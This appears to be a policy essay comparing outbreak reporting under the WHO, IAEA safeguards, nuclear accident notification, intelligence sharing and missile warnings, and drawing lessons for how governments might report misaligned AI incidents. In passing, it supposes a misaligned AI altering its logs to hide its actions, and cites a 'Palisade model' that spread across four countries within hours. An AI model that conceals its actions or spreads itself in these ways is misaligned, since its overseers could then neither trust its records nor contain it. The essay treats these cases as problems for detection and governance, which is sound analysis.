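In November 2021 South African scientists, who had built one of the world's better systems for sequencing the coronavirus, noticed a heavily mutated variant. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. On 26 November the WHO named the variant Omicron and classed it as a variant of concern. The same day the United States announced restrictions covering eight countries and the European Union announced its own, although the WHO had advised against such bans.

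Omicron had already left the region. Dutch officials soon found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, when most of the world had not yet heard of it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants. South African scientists warned that they could run short of laboratory supplies, which arrived on the flights that other countries had cancelled. The American ban lasted until 31 December, when Omicron was spreading widely in the United States.

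Each government decided separately about its own border, with little information and with voters who would blame it for doing too little. None set out to punish honesty. A ban on flights from a distant country did the government imposing it fairly little harm and might have delayed the variant's arrival, but South Africa suffered the combined effect of all the bans. The governments had little reason to consider how the next country to find a dangerous variant would behave after seeing this. Under these incentives, a state that looks harder for variants loses more because it finds more. It can avoid the loss by reporting late or by not building the laboratories at all.

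Many states adopt stricter measures than the WHO advises, but most do not. Rhymer and Speare, in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2017), looked for the travel measures of all 196 states then covered by the regulations and found that 58 had exceeded or disregarded the recommendations. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission, and 15 imposed other substantial restrictions. Roughly 70% of states are not known to have broken with the advice, but 43 entry bans are a heavy burden for three small economies.

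The same thing happened in 2026. When Tedros declared the emergency on 17 May, he thanked Congo and Uganda for their frankness, and the WHO said that no country should close its borders. The next day the United States barred certain foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, according to the CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) lists entry bans by Jordan and Bahrain from 19 May, and by Canada from 27 May. The American, Canadian and Bahraini bans included South Sudan, although the WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) still named only Congo and Uganda as countries that had detected the virus. In July the United States also stopped its own citizens in Congo from taking commercial flights home until they had spent 21 days in a third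 country.

In June the United States urged European countries to impose similar restrictions, but the European Commission saw no evidence that they were needed. The Dutch airline KLM still cancelled its flights to Entebbe, near Kampala, because some countries were restricting people who had recently passed through, including its crews. Restrictions by a few governments can therefore cut a country's links with places that have imposed no ban.

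In Kampala in June, Tedros asked governments to reconsider the restrictions. He said that Uganda was reporting openly and that the restrictions hurt its economy while doing little against the disease, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Congo's health minister called the bans discriminatory but admitted that his country's initial response had been inadequate, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Congo was then negotiating with Washington to end the American ban early, offering evidence that its response had improved. The best argument for such restrictions is that they can pressure a weak health service to improve, but they also applied to Uganda.

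Although Uganda had been subject to a ban itself, in October it barred people who had been in Congo from transiting through the country, after a traveller who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Nigeria (allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026)).

It is hard to show how much all this discourages reporting, because an outbreak that a government successfully hides leaves no record. Congo and Uganda reported Ebola in 2026 despite what had happened to South Africa, but Ebola is difficult to hide for long and both countries needed foreign help. The temptation to stay silent is probably greater when the early signs are ambiguous and a government can plausibly wait for more evidence. Many early signs of misaligned AI would be ambiguous, and if a country reported them, other governments could block its AI services or network traffic while rivals with the same problem said nothing.

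### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

After COVID-19, WHO members negotiated changes to the regulations for two years and came close to failing. They finally adopted a package on 1 June 2024. It adds a second, higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must already amount to an international emergency and meet four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
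- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action across whole governments and societies.

The higher level does not give the WHO power to order states to act. The amendments also require each state to have a national authority that coordinates its work under the regulations, and they put more emphasis on fair access to vaccines and medicines.

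Amendments to the regulations take effect for every state that does not reject them in time, whereas the nuclear test ban needs ratification. Most states had until 19 July 2025 to reject the new amendments, which came into force two months later. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had more time because they had rejected an earlier change that shortened the deadlines. The new amendments took effect in September 2026 for any of these four states that did not object.

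The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and Italy and Israel also refused them. American officials argued that they threatened national sovereignty, even though the WHO's recommendations are still not binding. A state that opts out is still bound by the earlier version, so governments now follow slightly different rules during the same outbreak.

The United States also left the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The withdrawal matters more for detection than for response, because the WHO could never overrule American border policy. The United States had been the WHO's largest contributor, and American laboratories and disease specialists had long supported its work. The 2026 Ebola emergency began less than four months after the withdrawal took effect.

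### What happened after the last two alarms

The two most recent emergencies differ greatly in how quickly the WHO declared them. Scientists detected a new variant of mpox in Central Africa in September 2023, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until 14 August 2024. The African Union's health agency had declared one for the continent the day before. The WHO ended its emergency on 5 September 2025.

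WHO sounded the alarm over Ebola in 2026 within two days of confirmation, but the epidemic kept growing. Congo had 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). By 17 November it had 11,613, including 5,678 deaths, and WHO called insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Only the West African epidemic has been larger. Of the 720 people who died in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 died outside treatment centres, which suggests that health workers were still finding many patients too late or not at all. Tedros kept the emergency in force on 18 November, and WHO (2026) issued new recommendations nine days later, calling for better security and faster research.

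Uganda received the same warning on the same day. It postponed the Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people, and by late August it had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda started with two imported cases and Congo with hundreds of suspected ones in a war zone, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two governments. Uganda's neighbours were still in danger despite its success. Congo's epidemic continued, and Kenya and Nigeria later had cases. By mid-November, Kenya and Nigeria had stopped finding new cases and were waiting out the 42 days required before they could declare their outbreaks over.

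## Nuclear inspection and accident notification at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has agreements that oblige most states to let its inspectors in, whereas the WHO has to stay out of a country that refuses its investigators. The IAEA's inspections, called safeguards, check that governments are not turning nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. The agency also runs a system through which states warn one another of nuclear accidents. In that system it mostly passes messages on, and it depends on the state where the accident occurred to send the first one.

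### From a declaration to the Security Council

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In 2024, 182 states had such safeguards agreements in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

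Each state begins by declaring what material it has, where it is and how its nuclear facilities are laid out. Inspectors then visit to count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. Between visits they leave cameras running and put seals on containers, so that they can tell later whether anyone has opened them. Where a plant handles material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, there is nothing to count, so they draw up a balance for a set period:

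material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The difference between a plant's recorded and measured nuclear material should be zero but rarely is, because every measurement has an error. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1%, it could lose track of 80 kg even if none had been stolen. Because that is enough for several bombs, inspectors do not rely on these calculations alone.

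Inspectors also assume that the operator may be trying to deceive them. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists ways an operator could do this, such as falsifying records, tampering with cameras, replacing fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors have left. A state might take a large amount of material at once, which frequent visits are meant to catch, or a little at a time, which the material balance over a longer period is meant to catch.

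The IAEA's staff evaluate inspection results and report their conclusions every year. If they find that a state has broken its agreement, the matter goes to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. Those governments can vote to declare the state in non-compliance, call on it to remedy the breach and report it to the United Nations Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

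### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors cannot watch every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA had to decide how large a loss they must be able to detect, and how quickly. It bases the size on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount includes material that would be wasted in making the bomb. The IAEA bases the time allowed for detection on the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

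| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

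Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb.

The conversion times assume that the state has already built the factories it needs, rehearsed with substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. According to the text reproduced in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time under those assumptions. But with the most dangerous material, a state this well prepared could shape stolen metal into bomb parts in ten days, while the inspectors might not be due for another three weeks. Few states are likely to be so well prepared, and the estimates leave out transport and final assembly, so the real margin is probably wider than the table indicates.

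The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating them as the minimum needed for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The IAEA's choice of figure is partly a budget decision, because adopting the lower one would require it to inspect about twice as often, at its members' expense.

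### Looking for what states do not declare

The original system focused on facilities that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had regularly visited. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this persuaded governments to strengthen the inspections.

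The main result was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that states can add to their safeguards. A state that adopts it must declare more, including its uranium mines and its manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuges. It must also admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can swab surfaces and have a laboratory check the samples for specks of uranium, which can reveal work that ended years before. In 2024, 137 states had a protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

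To find a secret site, inspectors usually need to know where to look. The IAEA has no spies, so it relies partly on what national intelligence agencies choose to tell it. In 2018, for example, Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret store of nuclear equipment. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. The agency then had its own evidence and did not have to rely solely on an accusation from Iran's enemy.

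Checking tips matters because some are false. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Even accurate intelligence is selective, since governments are more likely to inform on their rivals than on their friends.

Baker finds no known major failure where states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This is encouraging, but the record would not include violations that nobody discovered. The protocol is also voluntary, and states with something to hide have the most reason to refuse it.

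### What inspectors knew about Iran in June 2025

Iran had applied the protocol for a time but stopped in 2021. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at its declared plants, and by June 2025 they had recorded a stock of 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports a matching warning from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful.

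A state can enrich uranium to 60% without breaking its safeguards agreement, provided it declares the enrichment. The Board's formal complaint against Iran concerned older work. Its resolution of 12 June 2025, published as IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cited the agency's conclusion that Turquzabad and two other undeclared locations had been part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over such sites amounted to non-compliance. The agency could not say whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden.

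Nineteen states voted for the resolution and eleven abstained, while Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to a Reuters story carried by MyJoyOnline. The Board put off its formal report to the Security Council and said it still supported a diplomatic solution. Detection had worked reasonably well, since the inspectors knew the size of the declared stock and had traced secret work about two decades old, but governments could not agree on what to do about either.

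Iran told the agency on the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It should have provided design information as soon as it decided to build, under a rule it had accepted in 2003 and later refused to apply. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

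### What inspectors have known since the strikes

The inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Iran passed a law restricting cooperation in the summer of 2025, and Grossi replied that it could not create obligations for the IAEA, according to Iran International. The two sides agreed in September on a way to resume inspections. But in November the Board passed another resolution, demanding information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement in response (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile used the 2015 nuclear deal to restore the Security Council's earlier sanctions, which Russia and China refused to recognise.

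On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) says this war has also damaged nuclear facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Both may be right if the later damage was small.

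On 10 June 2026, the Board adopted a further resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. In it, the Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance, and the Board again deferred its report to the Security Council.

By November 2026 the inspectors had gone 17 months without verifying material that they should normally check every month. That quarter they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. The figure of 440.9 kg is the last estimate from before the war. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reports that the IAEA cannot say how large the stock is today, what form it is in or where it is. The agency knows that Iran stored highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and it has reported worrying activity there in early February 2026, according to the Institute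 for Science and International Security (2026), an American think tank. Reuters reports that diplomats believe the enrichment plant Iran declared in June 2025 is in the same tunnels, but the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

### Who ended the inspections

In a joint statement on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said, citing Grossi, that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran blames the attacks. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has demanded an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime (PressTV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections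 of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). On 29 November he ruled out inspections while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes (PressTV, *Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026).

The dates support part of each account. Iran had obstructed the agency for years before the strikes, so they cannot explain all the gaps in the agency's knowledge. But inspectors could still measure the declared uranium until the strikes ended their access, and Iran's refusal to restore it has prolonged the gap.

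Iran also argues that inspections could help its enemies choose targets. The United States sits on the Board, so it would learn what the inspectors found, and it is offering up to $20 million for information about the programme. The argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but it is not foolish while the two countries are at war. However, the United States and Israel have their own intelligence and did not need the IAEA to find the main plants.

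Some Iranian officials went further in 2025 and accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack. The Board's vote came a day before the first strikes, but a campaign on that scale takes far longer to plan. The vote may have made the attack easier to justify without causing it.

Defenders of the strikes can reply that inspectors only measured Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, whereas the bombs destroyed much of it. That is a real gain if the aim was to delay a weapon. But the strikes also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium already made, which is the part of the programme that would be easiest to move and hide. A shared detection system cannot stop one member from giving up everyone's access in exchange for such a delay, because each state decides on its own response.

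### How Sweden found out about Chernobyl

The IAEA's second system came out of an accident that the Soviet government tried to keep quiet. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away, sounded when a worker walked past. The staff found radioactive material on his shoes. They first suspected a leak in their own plant and sent most of the workforce home.

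Other places in Sweden then reported high readings, which made a leak at Forsmark unlikely. The mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials denied knowing of one. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, the Soviet news agency published a statement of a few sentences.

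Governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) five months later, and it came into force within another month. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

The convention applies if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another state. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected what happened, when and where, directly or through the IAEA. It must then promptly supply the information they need to protect themselves, such as the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, its own radiation measurements and the protective steps it is taking.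 The IAEA passes the notification on to all members. Every state keeps a contact point open around the clock.

The notification convention sets no deadline in hours, gives no right to inspect and imposes no penalty for failing to notify. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may do so voluntarily.

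Today, the contact points send notifications through a secure IAEA website, and the agency's emergency centre in Vienna follows up on them. Separately, a European platform collects radiation readings in near real time from thousands of automatic stations, and an IAEA system does the same worldwide. A government can therefore see a rise in radiation abroad before anyone has explained it, which Sweden could not do in 1986.

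Automatic readings do not always lead to an explanation. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive fission product. Scientists traced the air back to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied any accident and no state sent a notification. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia may have had no duty to report the release even if it came from there.

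### Why accidents are easier to report than violations

A government that reports an accident admits to bad luck or carelessness, while one that reports its own violation admits that it meant to deceive, gives up the project and invites sanctions or worse. Governments also have more to gain from reporting accidents, because they may need foreign doctors, equipment and advice, and because they could be downwind of the next accident and would want to be warned. Other countries' instruments will probably detect a large release anyway, so staying silent would delay discovery by only a few days.

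These tendencies have exceptions. The Soviet Union hid an accident, and South Africa's experience with Omicron shows that an honest report of something nobody intended can still harm the country that makes it. States also sometimes report their own violations. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. The Board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. South Korea was an American ally and the amount was far below a significant quantity, so a rival of the United States might not expect the same leniency. Still, the case suggests that a government is more willing to admit a violation when it is small, when individual scientists can be blamed, and when inspectors might soon discover it anyway.

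### Where a misaligned AI incident falls

From the government's point of view, a misaligned AI incident is closer to an accident. By definition, neither the developer nor the operator intended what the system did, and the country may need foreign help to contain it. But a report might also reveal that a company had ignored safety rules, or that a ministry was running a secret project. The event would then be both an accident and evidence of a violation, and officials would probably hesitate while they worked out how to classify it.

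Evidence of misaligned AI is more like the evidence in nuclear safeguards. Most of it would be on the computers of the company or agency running the system, alongside commercial and military secrets. Traces of the system abroad could look like ordinary hacking, so other governments would have less chance of exposing a state that kept quiet than Sweden had in 1986, when it detected fallout from Chernobyl.

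Unlike radioactive material, an AI system might also conceal what it was doing. Safeguards protect against dishonest operators and the accident convention relies on honest ones, but an honest operator of a misaligned AI system could still pass on false information if the system had altered its logs. A warning network would therefore need some of the inspectors' methods, such as independent measurements and tamper-resistant records, even among governments that trust one another.

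The reasoning behind the timeliness goals could also apply to AI. It would mean estimating the shortest time between the first detectable sign and irreversible harm, then checking at shorter intervals. Nuclear engineers can estimate conversion times, which range from days to a year, but there is no agreed figure for AI. The Palisade model spread through four countries in less than three hours, which suggests that monthly visits would be useless and monitoring would have to be continuous.

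Baker is fairly optimistic that states could accept inspections of the chips used to train AI, given enough preparation, partly because nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are. He argues that they should therefore tolerate disclosing where their data centres are. He wrote this in 2023, before the strikes on Iran. A government that fears attack may now be less willing to disclose these locations, particularly if its adversaries sit on the body that receives them.

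Keeping notification separate from inspection, as the IAEA does, would probably help. A first report could be limited to what other states need to protect themselves, such as how the system spreads and how to recognise it, without the data centre's location or the model's design. More governments might then report early. Those determined to hide an incident still would not, and other states would have to discover it through their own or their allies' intelligence services.

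## Intelligence alliances, missile warning and cyber threat exchanges

Each intelligence service decides what to release, to whom and on what conditions. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, every member state can obtain the same recordings, but a spy agency can give a report to one ally and withhold it from another. Because they keep this control, governments share secrets that they would not put into a common pool. They can also stop sharing if they dislike how a partner uses the information.

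### The Five Eyes and originator control

The best-known intelligence alliance grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. The two governments signed the secret UKUSA agreement in March 1946 and later extended it to Canada (1948) and to Australia and New Zealand (1956), according to *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), a press release from the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. Each side pledged to give the other all its communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", as quoted in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. The exchange covered every stage from intercepting foreign messages to breaking codes and translating the results. They also agreed not to spy on each other and to tell no third party about the agreement.

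Agencies in the five countries share intelligence with one another unless they have a reason to withhold it, but they need a reason to share it with anyone else.

Even inside the group, the agency that supplies a piece of intelligence keeps control of it. Under this rule, known as originator control, a recipient must ask before passing the information to another country, publishing it or using it in court. If Australia wanted to warn Indonesia on the basis of an American intercept, it would first need permission from Washington. The rule exists because a report can reveal how an agency obtained the information. A foreign ministry that discovers someone is reading its messages will change its codes, and the whole group will lose the source.

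Originator control makes agencies more willing to share, but it slows warnings that have to cross several borders. It also makes it harder for members to form a shared view of a threat, because they often do not know what the others have received. Because agencies disguise their sources, a government that receives the same report from two allies may not realise that both got it from one informant.

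### Missile warnings and false alarms

Governments agree on the conditions for missile warnings in advance because there is no time to ask permission while a missile is in the air. American satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch. As Ryabikhin noted in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), only the United States and Russia then had full-scale early-warning systems, so most other countries needed another country's data.

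The United States has shared missile warnings with other countries through its Shared Early Warning System since the 1990s. It negotiates with each country separately and provides "selected region-specific missile warning information", according to a U.S. Air Force budget document. Burke (2012), in *AFSPC supports NATO ballistic missile defense declaration at NATO summit*, reported that NATO was receiving satellite data as accurate and timely as the data American forces received.

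*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) uses a partly censored American instruction from 2011 to describe these regional warnings. Operators send them in near real time, with the estimated time to impact and the estimated impact point or area at risk, and update them as the data improve.

The instruction sets different standards for regional and strategic warnings. In a regional attack, people may have only minutes to take shelter, so operators report as fast as they can, accept "the increased likelihood of false event reports", and cancel any report that turns out to be wrong. A warning of an attack on North America must be unambiguous, because the president might respond with nuclear weapons. The strategic system is therefore designed to detect a launch with two unrelated kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radars.

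The tolerable number of false alarms therefore depends on how people will respond to an alarm. If members of a network choose their own responses, no single threshold will suit them all. The network could send early data marked as unconfirmed and leave each government to wait for confirmation before taking drastic action. For a suspected rogue AI system, a ministry might change its passwords on weak evidence but want much stronger evidence before shutting down a data centre.

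### Sharing warnings without sharing the fight

On 19 December 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea announced that they had fully activated a real-time exchange of warning data on North Korean missiles, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense (2023). Japan and South Korea had each exchanged such data with the United States before, but relations between them were often too poor for them to exchange it with each other. South Korean radars are closer to the launch sites, while Japanese radars are better placed to follow a missile that comes down far out at sea. The two countries have little time, since a missile from North Korea would reach Tokyo in about eight minutes in a simulation in the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021).

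The Gulf states went further in separating detection from response in April 2024, when Iran fired about 300 missiles and drones at Israel. The War Zone's *Intel From Saudi Arabia, UAE Helped Defend Israel Against Iranian Attack* reports that Gulf radars sent tracks of the incoming weapons to a US-run air operations centre. Iranian officials had also briefed Gulf governments two days earlier so that they could protect their airspace, and word of the plan reached Washington. But Breaking Defense's *Spurred by Iran, US and Gulf nations meet* (2024) notes that none of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council is known to have taken a direct part in the defence. They helped defend Israel, with which some of them had no diplomatic relations, without having to fire at Iran.

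### Why Qatar heard too late

On 9 September 2025, Israeli aircraft over the Red Sea fired ballistic missiles at Hamas leaders in Doha, Qatar. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region. *Sensors Worked, Alerts Failed* (Ziyade, 2025) reports that American systems detected the attack, but the warning reached Qatar about ten minutes after impact. The military had told President Trump, who asked his envoy Steve Witkoff to warn the Qataris.

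Ziyade contrasts this with January 2020, when Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. The missiles were in the air for about six minutes. Operators in Colorado passed on the warning in half the time allowed, through what one of them called a simple phone call, and nobody died. Ziyade concludes that American policy puts Israel's freedom of action above America's obligations to other partners. Derek France, the American air commander in the region, instead said that his systems were typically focused on Iran and that the attack came from an unexpected direction.

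The comparison does not show which of these explanations is right. In 2020 the Americans were expecting an attack and protecting their own troops, so the case is weak evidence of how they would warn an ally who was taken by surprise. But surprise does not explain why the message went through a president and an envoy after the sensors had detected the missiles. The route suggests that officials treated a warning about one partner's attack on another as a political matter, even if nobody meant to delay it.

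Nine days later the Gulf states agreed to speed up work on an early-warning system that links their own sensors, as Stimson Center's *A Turning Point for Gulf Security* describes. Governments that rely on an ally for warnings about AI would have a similar worry if the AI system belonged to one of the ally's own companies or to a country with closer ties to the ally.

### The warning centre that never opened in Moscow

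Russia and the United States have also tried to pool missile warnings. In 1995 the Russian military briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American nuclear missile. The Cato Institute has argued that Russia's decaying warning satellites made another such mistake more likely. In 1998 the two countries' presidents agreed to exchange warning data. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a temporary joint centre operated successfully over the turn of the millennium, when both sides feared that computers would mishandle the date. In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center.

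The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), published in Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States, sets out a careful plan for two rivals to share launch data. Officers from both countries would run the centre together, under two heads with equal rights. For every launch they would exchange the time, the general class of missile, the area it came from and its direction. For ballistic missiles they would add the expected area and time of impact. The data would arrive in "near real time, if possible".

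The two adversaries did not have to reveal which sensor had detected a launch. Neither could pass the other's data to anyone else without written consent, which was in effect originator control. The centre would also help them resolve ambiguous signals, but it had no say over how either government responded.

The memorandum left taxes and liability for later, and most construction could not begin until the United States and Russia had agreed on liability. They argued for years over whether American organisations working in Russia should pay Russian taxes and be liable for damage. In late 2006 they settled the same dispute for another project, and American officials hoped to copy the solution, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. By then, however, the United States planned to station ten missile interceptors in Poland. Two Russian officials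 said in April 2007 that Russia would not want to reveal sensitive details of its warning systems if the plan went ahead. The centre never opened, and the ten-year memorandum expired.

Taxes are a poor reason to give up a safeguard against accidental nuclear war, and the length of the dispute suggests that neither government thought the centre urgent. By the time a solution appeared, relations had worsened and the data had become more sensitive. Ryabikhin, who thinks the two sides had been very close to opening the centre, says most experts still consider it a useful idea.

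Sharing also posed a technical difficulty, because raw satellite data can reveal how sensitive a sensor is. Each side would probably want to filter its data first, but the National Academy of Sciences points out that filtering takes time and may raise doubts about whether the data are still sound. The CTBTO can avoid this problem because its stations exist only to monitor a treaty, whereas warning satellites are part of each country's defences.

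A more modest arrangement has lasted longer. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other before they test long-range missiles. When they stopped exchanging data on their nuclear forces in 2023, Russia said it would continue these notices, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US, Russia Stop Sharing Nuclear Forces Data*. Each state reports only its own launches and reveals nothing about its sensors. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to begin an AI channel with notices about their own systems than with pooled surveillance.

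### When contributors object to the response

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in public at the White House. It used the pause as leverage over Ukraine's war policy, and resumed sharing once Ukraine had accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine used American intelligence to choose targets and anticipate Russian attacks, so the pause put its defences at risk as well as its offensives.

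Later that year some American allies held back intelligence from Washington. American forces had been destroying suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. By 11 November they had acknowledged 19 strikes, which had killed 76 people, according to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*. Britain had long helped the United States identify such boats. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Britain stopped sharing intelligence on them because it considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit. The prime minister's office did not deny the story, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*.

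Other governments chose different limits. Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Colombia's president ordered law enforcement agencies to suspend dealings with American security agencies for as long as the attacks continued. Two members of Congress, Himes and Castro (2025), quoted his order in a letter to the American intelligence director. They also quoted the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services. The military intelligence chief had said that "sometimes we don't share things anymore", and his civilian counterpart had spoken of the need to watch for politicised intelligence and human rights violations.

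Britain objected to the boat strikes because of the harm to other people and its own possible share of the blame. The strikes did not harm Britain, whereas South Africa suffered harm itself after it reported Omicron. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* argues that governments have a legal duty to stop helping with the strikes. If so, they would be required to withhold intelligence.

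Even when each state chooses its own response, that response can therefore harm shared detection. Contributors can see what others do with their information and adjust what they send. If one government used a shared warning to justify bombing a foreign data centre, others might stop reporting where suspicious AI systems were running. All states would then have less warning, including those not involved in the bombing.

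The cases from 2025 also suggest that the damage can stay limited. Britain withheld one category of intelligence, and the Five Eyes alliance continued. Selective sharing makes this possible, whereas a country that hosts a nuclear monitoring station cannot withhold its data from one member without withholding it from all. Britain's decision did not end the strikes, and the death toll had reached 83 when Just Security published its legal argument. Canada's approach allows more sharing, but it works only if the recipient respects the condition.

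### Cyber threat exchanges

In November 1988 a self-copying program written by an American student spread much further than he intended and slowed thousands of computers. The US government responded by funding the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Most countries now have a national team that collects reports of attacks, warns organisations at home and exchanges information with teams abroad. Many industries, such as banking, have their own information-sharing centres, and several proposals would create similar centres for AI.

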